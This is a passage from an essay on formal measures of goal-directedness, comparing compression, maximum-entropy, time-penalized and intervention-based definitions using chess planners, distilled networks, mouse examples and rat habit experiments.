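No player can then score more than c, however well it plays. If the only question is how to win at chess, the same low limit applies to Stockfish, the trained network and a perfect player.

Kosoy later realized that the Solomonoff prior avoids this problem. The prior is not computable, so no program can carry out the instruction "find the best policy" exactly. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected utility under such a prior, has an infinite g. Computable policies have finite values of g, but these can be arbitrarily high.

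Some very capable planners seem to score low even then. One example is a program that approximates AIXI by searching with an enormous budget. Its description needs to specify only the goal, the search procedure and the size of the budget, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The program would pursue its goal extremely well, but K would be only slightly larger than the complexity of the goal, so g could not be very high. The argument is heuristic, but Kosoy accepts the point and regards the time-free measure as a toy model, to be replaced by one that penalizes computation.

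Kosoy also hopes that such a measure could identify *which* goal a policy has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour is not enough to identify it. They prove that a policy can be split into a planning algorithm and a reward function in more than one way, and that preferring simple splits doesn't solve the problem. A chess player that always wins might be a superb planner that wants to win, or a perfectly incompetent planner that wants to lose. The two descriptions differ in length by only a few bits, but someone who wanted to help the player would need to know which was true.

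Kosoy's measure excludes the incompetent planner by considering only goals that the policy achieves well. One can object that this is an assumption about the player, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need such assumptions and can't get them from observation alone. Still, the assumption is mild for a strong chess program and much bolder for people.

Even with this assumption, a policy doesn't fully determine its goal. Kosoy conjectured that an ideal policy fixes its utility function, at least locally, up to a change of scale and starting point, but then accepted a simple counterexample. If an ideal chess player never opens with a rook's pawn, changing its utility function to place no value on games that begin that way would leave its play unchanged. Behaviour therefore reveals little about how much a player values outcomes that it always avoids. Kosoy has suggested that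 some modified version of the conjecture may be true.

### Scoring predictions without a simplicity prior

Like Orseau and colleagues, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on Dennett's intentional stance in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much attributing a goal helps to predict behaviour. It leaves out description length, so it doesn't penalise a utility function for having a million arbitrary parameters.

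To make predictions from a goal, one needs a model of how something with that goal would act, including something that isn't very good at pursuing it. For every level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that reaches this level, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and the skill. For a single decision, the model chooses action d in situation s with a probability

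π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]).

With β = 0 the choice is completely random, and with a very large β it is almost always the best one. If n actions are available, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ].

One finds the β that best predicts what the system does and measures how much better the prediction is than random guessing. For a series of decisions, the model accounts for later consequences, and the score adds up over the decisions.

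In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

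The maximum entropy model handles mistakes better than the nearly greedy model does because it makes worse mistakes less likely. A nearly greedy chess player that misses the best move is as likely to leave its queen hanging as to choose the second-best move. BT4 behaves more like the maximum entropy model, since its second choice was usually right when its first was wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its goal-directedness score fell toward zero, as it should. They also made the goal easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. The score for that goal fell even though the policies were still optimal, because succeeding at something easy is weak evidence of trying. They then used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted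 the behaviour, and the score for that function stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest part of the target, so they behaved as if only those squares were the goal.

A policy that minimizes utility scores as high as one that maximizes it. A chess player that always found the quickest way to lose would therefore score as strongly directed toward winning. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving such policies a negative score would fix this.

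Without a penalty for complexity, something else has to exclude the utility function that merely rewards the system's own actions. MacDermott and colleagues leave this to the researcher, who chooses which variables utility can depend on. The researcher might allow utility to depend on the mouse's position, for instance, but not on its decisions. If utility can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell us little.

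This choice requires care, as chess shows. Excluding moves but allowing utility to be any function of the board position would not be enough, because the position after a move usually reveals the move. A utility function could reward only the positions that a particular player moves into, and even a player whose moves made no sense would then get nearly the maximum score. Letting utility depend only on the result of the game could avoid this. Here a person has to rule out the contrived function, whereas Kosoy's measure would reject it because of its length.

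Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) criticize this reliance on the researcher's choices in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask how one could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin, or in under a certain number of minutes. MEG can compare such goals only if someone has written them down. They also imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is doing, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Chess has a version of this problem, since MEG can evaluate a move only against a fixed opponent.

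Some of their other examples are less damaging. If every direction leads the mouse into the same black hole, random movement looks like purposeful movement. MEG would presumably give every policy a score of zero here, which seems right if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues treat it. A chess position where every move loses also provides no evidence about what a player wants. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score reflects how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective quantity. Dennett might not have objected, since his stances were always relative to an observer, but it means that two careful researchers could measure the same chess network and disagree.

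### An exact copy gets the same verdict

None of these measures can distinguish a planner from an exact fast copy. Let π₁ be the planner's policy and π₂ the copy's, with π₁(h) = π₂(h) for every history h. Any rule or utility function then gives their moves the same probabilities, so the mixtures M_d and M_g and the probability of being an agent are the same for both. Any program that produces the moves of one also produces the moves of the other, so K(π₁) = K(π₂). Both achieve the same expected utility for every goal and every set of beliefs, so the set of competing policies π′ is the same for both, and g(π₁) = g(π₂). Their MEG scores match for the same reason.

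Description-length measures that don't count computing time therefore don't favor the planner over the fast player. If such a measure attributes no goal to the fast player, it attributes none to the planner either. The worry that description length wrongly rules out goals for fast policies doesn't apply to these measures, at least in that form. The network seems like a mass of weights and the planner seems to have a simple aim because we are comparing the programs as written, a billion bytes against perhaps a few thousand, and K doesn't depend on how each program is written.

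Attributing goals in this way gives the same goals to any two systems that behave identically in every possible situation. Whether this is a strength depends on what one wants from the idea of a goal. People often ask about a system's goals to predict how capable or dangerous it is, which depends on what it does, so it would be odd if two such systems had different goals. A critic can answer that goals may be causes of behaviour, as anger is a cause of punches. Two people can behave the same way when only one of them is angry, so anger is not a fact about behaviour alone.

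In practice, an observer has only a record of some games, not the complete function, and has to guess how the player would act elsewhere. Knowing whether the player searches or reacts can improve that guess, so even a person who defines goals purely by behaviour has good reason to look inside the network.

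## What changes when computing time is charged

Measures that ignore running time cannot distinguish a planner from an exact fast copy. Several researchers would add a penalty for running time, but this revives the worry that fast policies may not have goals. A program that contains the goal of winning and searches for moves is short and slow, while a program that contains the trained weights is long and fast. If the penalty is large enough, the program with the weights becomes the better description of the player, and that description doesn't include the goal.

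### Reasons to count time

Orseau and colleagues compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device. They note that a device with a planner inside can match the agent account using a fixed number of extra bits. If the comparison also penalizes devices for running time, the penalty includes the time spent planning, which makes the two accounts easier to distinguish.

Cryptography provides another example. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string. The string has a low K because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. But as Finzi and colleagues point out, nobody without the seed can distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses in a feasible amount of time. A short description doesn't help an observer with a limited computing budget if it takes too long to find or use.

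A third reason is that Kosoy's time-free measure g gives low scores to some very capable planners, because explicit optimizers are short programs. The commenter who raised this objection considered a policy π_n that approximates AIXI with a search budget n. If c is the length of the search procedure, then

K(π_n) ≤ K(U) + K(n) + c.

g is the complexity of the simplest policy that does as well, minus the complexity of the goal, so the score for U cannot be much more than K(n) + c. The commenter suggested choosing n with the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that its value at (4, 2) has 19,729 digits. That number can be described in very few bits, so a program with almost unlimited foresight would hardly score more than c. Some other goal might give it a higher score, but the commenter thought this would happen only in odd cases.

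Kosoy replied that a realistic version would count computation as well as length. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the budget above adds 65,536 bits, and the optimizer no longer counts as a simple policy. Kosoy would eventually like to base the measure on a "frugal" prior, a way of describing worlds that makes good planning feasible in them, but finding one is an open problem.

### Kt, the speed prior and hard limits

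The usual way to combine length and time is Leonid Levin's Kt complexity:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p outputs x in t steps }.

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. Doubling the running time adds one bit to the total, and making a program a thousand times slower adds about ten. The logarithm is a natural choice because trying every string of n bits takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Finding a string by brute force therefore adds about n bits for time, which is about as many bits as a program needs to store the string.

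Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate this with prime numbers. The fastest method they cite for producing an n-bit prime with certainty and without random choices takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. The program is very short because it needs only the method and the number n. Some 1,000-bit prime therefore has a tiny K and a Kt of at most about 500 bits plus small terms. Conversely, if there were 1,000-bit primes with a Kt of 100, a program could find one in roughly 2^100 steps by trying all short programs for suitable lengths of time.

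The speed prior turns the same idea into probabilities. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed it in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, while considering which computable universe an observer should expect to live in. A programmer with limited resources who wanted to simulate every universe would do best to run all programs side by side and give the shorter ones more time. Schmidhuber therefore proposed that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

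One can sample from the speed prior with a coin:

1. Toss the coin until it lands heads, and call the number of tosses i. The time budget is 2^i steps.
2. Start running a program whose bits are not yet known. Whenever it needs its next bit, toss the coin to choose one and halve the remaining budget.
3. Stop when the budget runs out.

A long program is unlikely here for two reasons. The coin has to produce all of its bits, and every bit also halves the time left to run it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

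S(x) ≈ Σ_p 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum covers all programs p that output x, and t(p, x) is the time each one takes. They propose a variant in which length counts only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

A 10-bit program that takes 1,000 steps contributes about one in a million to the variant, S_Kt, and one in a billion to the original. A predictor based on S_Kt makes a number of errors that grows only logarithmically with the length of a fixed sequence, provided some program can generate the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that its steps grow no faster than a fixed power of the length. But Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can compute S_Kt even approximately, and their method takes doubly exponential time. An observer who used this prior to penalize slow programs would therefore need far more time than most of those programs take.

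A third option is a hard limit. One fixes a time t in advance and looks for the shortest program that meets it:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : program p outputs x within t steps }.

Researchers still use both definitions, for example in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026). A hard limit requires choosing t, and Filan and colleagues criticize an older prediction method for depending on a similar arbitrary choice. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) adds that with such a limit, an object's complexity is a curve that falls as t rises, rather than a single value.

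Running time also depends on the machine, and *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* notes that no model of computation is the "right" one. This dependence matters much less for Kt than for a hard limit on running time. Lu and Oliveira use a standard machine that can simulate any other with a slowdown proportional to log t. For a program of 10^12 steps, the factor log t is about 40, which adds roughly 5 bits to Kt. The same slowdown can push a program over a hard limit and exclude it.

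### A toy example

Suppose three programs produce exactly the same chess moves. The first contains the goal of winning and a search procedure, the second contains the weights of a trained network, and the third contains the training code, which it runs before using the resulting network. The lengths of the second and third programs come from Byrnes's AlphaZero example, and the other numbers are invented.

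| Program | Length in bits | Steps for one move | Bits added by log₂ t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and planner | 10⁴ | 10^12 | 40 | 10,040 |
| Stored weights | 8 × 10⁹ | 10^10 | 33 | 8,000,000,033 |
| Training code | 4 × 10⁵ | 10^23 | 76 | 400,076 |

The planner takes a hundred times as long as the network, which adds only about 7 bits to its total, while its description is almost 8 billion bits shorter. Even a search of 10^120 steps would add only 399 bits. For the weights to have the lower total, the planner would need about 10^(2.4 billion) steps per move. In Schmidhuber's original prior, where length counts twice, the planner's advantage over the weights grows to almost 16 billion bits.

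Real networks show the same imbalance. Braun's small distilled student needed about a hundred times as many simulations as the original network to reach roughly the same strength. A logarithmic time penalty adds less than 7 bits for the extra simulations, while the student has over 5 million fewer weights. Kt and speed priors therefore favor a small network with a lot of search over a large network with none, so counting time this way does not remove the goal from the description of a fast player.

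### A fixed price per step, or a deadline

The result can change if every step costs the same. Suppose each step costs λ bits and the observer wants to describe M moves. The goal and planner then cost 10⁴ + 10^12 λM bits, and the weights cost 8 × 10⁹ + 10^10 λM. The weights are cheaper when

λM > 8 × 10⁹ / (10^12 − 10^10) ≈ 0.008.

At one bit per trillion steps, the weights score better after about 8 billion moves, or 200 million games at 40 moves each. At one bit per billion steps, this takes only 8 million moves, or 200,000 games. The answer therefore depends on how many steps count as one bit, which the theory doesn't specify. A fixed price per step makes sense for electricity bills, where the last hour of computing costs as much as the first.

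When time is very cheap, the training code can beat both of the others. At one bit per 10^14 steps, running the training costs a billion bits, which is less than the 8 billion needed to store the weights. Training is a single expense, and afterwards every move takes a hundredth of the planner's time. The training code overtakes the planner after

10^23 / (10^12 − 10^10) ≈ 10^11 moves.

This is the break-even formula for amortization, M* = T / (s − n), with the toy numbers filled in. An observer who applies a fixed penalty to every computing step switches descriptions at about the point where an engineer with the same amount of computation to run would switch players.

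A hard limit on computing time removes the goal most abruptly. At 10^11 steps per move, the planner and the training code are both too slow, and only the stored weights remain. If the limit is raised to 10^13 for the same player, the planner is fast enough again and wins by almost 8 billion bits.

But even with this planner excluded, a description that mentions winning could still fit the lower limit if its search were cut to a tenth of the length. The shortened search would sometimes predict the wrong move, so the description would need a list of corrections. Whether the goal stays in the description then depends on how long that list becomes.

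### When the copy is imperfect

Real distilled policies don't play exactly like their teachers, so describing them by their goal requires corrections anyway. Suppose recording the network's moves, given what the goal predicts, takes an average of r bits per move. If computing time isn't counted, the weights become the shorter description after about 8 × 10⁹ / r moves. For the earlier network that found the best move 63% of the time, r was about 2.7, so this takes 3 billion moves. For a network that followed the goal more closely, with an r of 0.1, it would take 80 billion.

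A fixed price per step simply adds to the cost of these errors. The weights then win after about

M = 8 × 10⁹ / (r + 9.9 × 10^11 λ)

moves. With r at 2.7 and a price of one bit per trillion steps, this comes to about 2.2 billion moves, and most of the pressure on the goal comes from the network's mistakes. At one bit per billion steps, the cost of computing dominates.

The training code also reproduces the network's mistakes, while a description based on the planner needs an extra 2.7 bits per move to account for them. The training code therefore becomes the shorter description after only about 144,000 moves. A logarithmic penalty for computing time adds 36 bits to the difference in length, which delays that point by 13 or 14 moves.

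This assumes that repeating the training takes little extra data. If the program has to include ten million human games at, say, 200 bits each, the games add 2 billion bits and postpone the change to about 740 million moves. If the training used random choices from physical noise, the program would also have to include a record of them, which could be longer than the weights.

Under a logarithmic penalty on computing time, an observer with enough data may well stop describing a real distilled player by its goal, but the player's speed has almost nothing to do with this.

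### Whose time counts

So far, every program's running time has counted against it. In the agents-and-devices test, the observer must also work out what a system with a given goal would do, and the time spent on this planning could be left uncounted. Orseau and colleagues noticed that if running time counts against the device explanation but planning time doesn't count against the agent explanation, everything may look like an agent.

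A machine that performs 10^12 steps of pointless arithmetic and twitches according to the result could be described either as a device or as an agent that wants to make exactly those twitches. Describing it as a device takes the length of its program plus 40 bits for computing time. The agent's utility function is perhaps 10 bits longer than the device program, because it has to run the same arithmetic and check whether the twitches match. If we don't count the time the utility function takes, the agent description is 30 bits shorter, which means odds of about a billion to one in favor of the machine pursuing a goal.

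Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for example by giving a utility function of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). If the twitching machine's utility function takes 1,000 bits, this adds another 1,000 bits to the agent account, far more than the 40 bits that account saved. For a real chess player, the agent account would recover the extra 1,000 bits in only about 450 moves if the goal predicts each move 2.2 bits better than random guessing does, as in the example with 63% accuracy.

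But the correction depends on which speed prior the devices use. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, a device's length counts once, so doubling the length of goals puts agents at a disadvantage. In Schmidhuber's original, a device's length already counts twice, so doubling the length of goals only treats the two alike, and the agent account is still not charged for planning. The twitching machine would then still be classified as an agent, although with odds of about a million to one. Charging both accounts for all the computing they need would be simpler.

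Even then, one has to decide what counts as part of the player. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on choices the observer makes beforehand, including where to draw the system's boundary. In the toy example, the trained player takes 10^10 steps to choose a move. An observer who derives the same move from the goal of winning takes 10^12, and including the training brings the count to 10^23. Only the first of these three counts would fit within a deadline of 10^11 steps.

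Orseau and colleagues also mention a prior that depends on the observer's own computing power and background knowledge. This is probably the most natural choice if the purpose of attributing a goal is prediction. The relevant computing time is then the time the observer needs to make the prediction, which is the same for the planner and its exact copy.

### Kosoy's five costs

Kosoy's version of the agency measure puts separate prices on training and acting. It represents a policy as a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations that runs once per step and can pass a memory state to the next step. A program P writes out the circuit. There are five costs:

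1. The length of P.
2. The time needed to act, measured by the size of the circuit.
3. The space needed to act, measured by the depth of the circuit or the logarithm of the number of memory states, whichever is larger.
4. The time P takes to run. For a trained policy, this is the time spent on training.
5. The space P needs while it runs.

The total cost C adds these up, each multiplied by a price, after taking the logarithm of the two times. The price of length is normally 1. The earlier condition for goal-directed intelligence of at least g stays the same, with C in place of K. Every policy π′ that does at least as well must satisfy

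C(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g.

The standard prior ζ₀ now also gives more weight to worlds that take less computing time. Kosoy's idea is that attributing a goal tells us something only if achieving the goal takes "hard work", which it can because finding good actions is often much harder than checking whether they succeeded.

The toy example shows how the prices matter. Let a be the price of doubling the time needed to act and b the price of doubling the time spent beforehand, and ignore space. Writing out the planner's circuit takes about 10^12 steps, since that is its size. The costs are then roughly

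- 10,000 + 40a + 40b for the planner,
- 400,000 + 33a + 76b for the distilled policy, described by its training.

If both rates are 1, the planner's total charge is about 10,080, which is still the lowest for playing this well. The score g can't exceed 10,080 minus the charge for the goal and beliefs. Without a charge for time, that limit would be only 80 lower. So Kosoy's reply to the commenter works for astronomical search budgets but does little for an ordinary chess engine, unless the rate for time is high.

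Suppose a is 100,000 and training is not charged. The charge is about 4.00 million for the planner and 3.72 million for the distilled policy. The distilled policy's existence therefore lowers the highest possible score by about 274,000, even for the planner, because g depends on the lowest charge among policies that do equally well, whichever policy is being assessed. If training is also charged and b is above about 7,500, the planner has the lowest charge again and the reduction disappears.

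A planner's goal-directedness score is defined over all possible policies, so a faster imitation that plays at least as well lowers the score even if nobody ever trains it. Training one only shows that playing this well takes less computing time than it appeared to. Imitations that play worse don't count, so real distilled chess players, which are usually several hundred rating points weaker than their teachers, don't lower their teachers' scores.

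The charge for memory can matter more than all of this, because Kosoy doesn't take its logarithm a second time. Training has to hold the network in memory. At a charge of 1 per bit, this adds at least 8 billion to the distilled policy's total, and describing the policy by how it was trained loses its main advantage over storing the weights. Kosoy leaves the size of the charges open, but expects that raising them can never lower a policy's score by more than a constant. If so, a player that counts as very intelligent when the charges are low would still count as very intelligent when they are high.

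The planner and its exact copy have the same policy, so C and g are the same for both, and none of these charges distinguishes them.

### Whether it is a mistake to deny the goal

If descriptions of a player's moves are limited to 10^11 steps per move, only the stored weights meet the limit, so they are the best permitted description of both the fast player and the planner. If this shows that the fast player doesn't want to win, it shows the same about the planner. To deny the goal to the fast player alone, one has to look at the program each player actually runs. Computing time is then an odd reason to prefer the planner, because the planner is slower, and it is the length of the network's weights that counts against it.

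The strongest reason to call the denial a mistake is that the two players beat the same opponents with the same moves, and the prediction "it will find a way to win" is equally reliable for both. There is also no clear point at which a planner would lose its goal by becoming faster. A planner could save the result of every search and reuse it whenever the same position came up again. After a few thousand games, it would play most of its openings from memory. It would be strange to say that it has no goal in the opening and acquires one around move 12, when it starts searching.

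Limited computing time can even make goals more useful. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Someone with unlimited time can predict the grid by running the rules, but someone with less time does better to learn about the larger patterns that appear, such as the "gliders" that travel across it. Similarly, predicting the player's next move from its goal takes a search, but predicting that it will beat a beginner takes almost no computing. The 10^11 limit rules out using the goal to predict exact moves, but not to predict who wins, which an observer with little time may care about more.

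The case for denying that distilled policies have goals begins with lookup tables. A table of every chess position would have more than 10^40 entries, but if they were sorted, finding the right one would take only about 130 comparisons. If the limit on computing time were strict enough, only the table could still be used to play. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) says that such a table feels like cheating, because all the real computation is already in its code and only routing remains. The same could be true of someone who answers a hard sum correctly from memory, without calculating anything.

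Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts a related argument about machines that hold conversations. Critics of the philosopher John Searle agreed that a giant table of replies would understand nothing. They argued that a compact, efficient program with the same replies would be different, because nobody could explain how it produced them with so few resources without supposing that it represents concepts and reasons with them. Aaronson finds the argument interesting but is reluctant to let efficiency decide whether something has a mind.

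By this argument, the chess network is a much stronger candidate than the table. It fits into 8 × 10⁹ bits what the table would need more than 10⁴⁰ bits to store, so it must be doing a great deal of computation. That computation need not involve thinking about winning, because the network could rely on a large collection of patterns that suggest good moves without representing what those moves lead to.

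This possibility is the best reason to deny that the fast player has the goal of winning. A planner chooses a move because of where it expects the move to lead. If the fast player computes nothing about outcomes, then winning plays no part in its choices while it is running, however reliably it wins. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that judging agency by outward performance can confuse mimicry with agency, and can lead people to assign moral responsibility or moral status where neither belongs. Playing as well as a planner is therefore not enough to justify assigning either to the fast player.

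However, running time is a poor test of whether a system computes anything about outcomes. The recurrent network that plays Sokoban is fast and has no built-in search, yet it represents competing routes and selects one. The twitching machine runs for 10^12 steps without computing anything about outcomes. A strict time limit would exclude the machine's program and might admit the network, while a looser one would admit both. Anyone who thinks that goals require computation about outcomes has to look for that computation directly.

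The denial may also not be a mistake about the player. If goal-directedness is only a matter of how well a model fits, as Rajcic and Søgaard hold, "no goal within 10^11 steps" can be true as a statement about which descriptions an observer has enough computing time to use. The observer makes a mistake if they conclude from this that the player is unlikely to win.

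## Testing for a goal by changing the rules or the reward

Two players that make the same moves in every ordinary game can still behave differently when the game changes. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah imagines two programs that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One reads the position and the rules and runs minimax, a search that assumes best play by both sides. The other looks up its move in a table, which is practical because tic-tac-toe has fewer than 6,000 positions.

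Suppose the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses. Given the new rule, the minimax program still plays perfectly. The table still completes a row whenever it can, so it loses to almost anyone. Shah argues that we attribute goals partly to predict what a system will do in new situations. "It wants to win" predicts the minimax program's moves under the new rule but not the table's.

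This is a good test of whether a program has the goal of winning, however the rules define it, but a weaker test of whether it has any goal at all. The table still plays like someone who wants three in a row, regardless of how the rules score it. Ruling out that goal too requires changing what the player's actions do. If every mark landed one square to the right of the chosen square, the table would no longer reliably get three in a row, whereas a minimax program given the shifted rule would choose the square to the left of its target.

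### A chess network under new rules

An ordinary chess network would fail a test that changes the rules or the reward, because its input describes only the board. A human player would also fail if nobody mentioned the change, so a fair test has to give the player information about the change in a form it can use.

Planners need the information too. In a chess variant called Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every white piece. Stockfish cannot play Horde, because its search aims at checkmate and White has no king. A modified version, Fairy-Stockfish, has Horde's rules built in. If the makers of an AlphaZero-style planner gave it a rule that giving checkmate loses the game, its search would score finished games correctly, but its network would still evaluate unfinished positions by the old rule.

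In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights to copy Stockfish's best moves, then tested it on Horde and on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start but keeps the goal of checkmate. In each variant, the network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish or Fairy-Stockfish. It also played on Lichess.

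| Game | What is new | Legal moves | Place among six programs | Share of Lichess players it outranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | Nothing | 99.92% | 3rd | 48.5% |
| Chess960 | Starting position | 99.36% | 5th | 42.9% |
| Horde | Pieces and Black's objective | 95.96% | 6th | 8.4% |

The network mostly followed the movement rules but played worse the more the game differed from its training. Its standing on Lichess hardly fell in Chess960, and Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also rely on memorized openings. A smaller network tested by Ruoss and colleagues had a Lichess rating of 2,054 in standard chess but only 1,539 in Chess960, where it played against other programs.

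In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White and apparently 45 as Black, whose objective had changed. (The paper's text gives 76 wins for Black, but its table of results implies that 76 is the total for both colors.) Capturing pieces is usually good in standard chess too, so a network that ignored the new objective would still make many of the right moves. The better result as Black is therefore not clear evidence that the network adapted to a new goal.

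### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of test to define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

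Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability p of 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability q of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Changing either p or q can reverse the best choice.

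| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% | Right |

In the formal model, ordinary variables describe what happens in one trial: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and U, which is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how it depends on the others. The mechanism variables for X and U are p and q, and the one for D is the mouse's decision rule.

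A researcher can intervene before or after the mouse has settled on its policy. Changing q and letting the mouse learn over many trials is a pre-policy intervention, and a mouse that wants cheese will change its rule. Moving the cheese in a single trial after learning has finished is a post-policy intervention. The mouse still goes right, but this doesn't show whether it would change its rule if it could learn again. The definition depends on how the mouse responds to pre-policy interventions.

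Further interventions distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. If the researcher gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents choose an optimal policy after every intervention. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model. If the model left out the cheese, the procedure would identify the mouse's position as the goal.

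Kenton and colleagues present their definition as an improvement on the compression approach of Orseau and colleagues, which they criticize for considering only what a system actually does. A compression measure might classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, even though the rock wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They add that if a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress.

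The second point seems right to me to carry more weight than the first.

 

The agents-and-devices test compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, a goal and a direct rule. For a rock, "it stays where it is" is a very short direct rule. The rock objection would be more serious for a system whose complicated behaviour served some purpose by pure luck.

Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that a frozen policy is in general not an agent, because most networks trained by reinforcement learning would adopt a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. They say the same of a thermostat, which would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers would count as an agent, as would a policy together with its training. This raises the separate question of whether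 the goal belongs to the policy or to the larger system.

The words "in general" matter, because a frozen policy can adapt if its input describes the change. Shah's test separates the minimax program from the table by adding the rules as an input, to which only the program responds. But engineers could distill a planner's moves under millions of rule sets into a single network that takes both the rules and the board as input. If the network copied the planner perfectly on all these inputs, it would pass whenever the planner did, and measures based on behaviour still couldn't distinguish the two.

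### Whether a meta-learned policy passes

A meta-learned policy adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed, so whether the policy changes depends on what one counts as the policy. The complete rule from histories to actions stays the same, but the network can behave differently after 50 trials with the cheese on the left than after 50 with it on the right. Kenton and colleagues describe a version of their test in which the mouse learns only from earlier trials, and the researcher measures its behaviour once learning has settled. A network with frozen weights could pass this version if it kept its memory between trials, but would fail if it lost its memory after each trial.

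How quickly a network adapts depends on its training. Suppose a network plays the mouse. In 99% of its training tasks the cheese was mostly on the right (q = 0.9), and in the other 1% it was mostly on the left (q = 0.1). The network plays optimally and now faces a task of the second kind. Each failure after going right multiplies the odds that the cheese is mostly on the left by 7/3, and each success divides them by 7/3. The odds start at 1 to 99, so the network switches to going left when failures outnumber successes by six. Failures occur in 70% of trials, so this takes 15 trials on average. If the two kinds of task had been equally common in training, a network that started by going right would switch after 2.5 trials on average.

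If the cheese was never on the left in training, the training doesn't determine what the network does when it is there. Such a policy therefore passes the test for the kinds of change it was trained on, but may fail for others. People also adapt to only some changes, though their range is much wider.

Some systems respond to experience without passing, such as the language models described earlier that improved almost as much when researchers reversed their scores.

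### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat presses less than rats whose food has kept its value, it has apparently combined two separate lessons, that pressing brings food and that the food is no longer good.

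The test leaves out the food because, if pressing still delivered food that the rat now disliked, it would punish every press, and even a pure habit would weaken.

In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that rats trained to press a lever for food pressed less after the food had lost its value. Adams also found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, which suggested that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a newer experiment with two flavors of a nutritional drink. Before each test, mice drank either the flavor they had worked for or the other one for 45 minutes. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavor they had worked for than after drinking the other. They drank similar amounts of both, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

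The experimenter has to check that the food has lost its value. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, pairing the food with nausea didn't affect the rats' lever pressing, but they visited the food tray less often, which showed that the food had lost its value. When pressing produced the food again, one group soon pressed less. Another group, which had received a drug that blocks a type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing at about the normal rate.

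Long training doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. They still pressed less when they had already drunk alcohol, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. Over time, some rats became more sensitive to the earlier drinking and others less.

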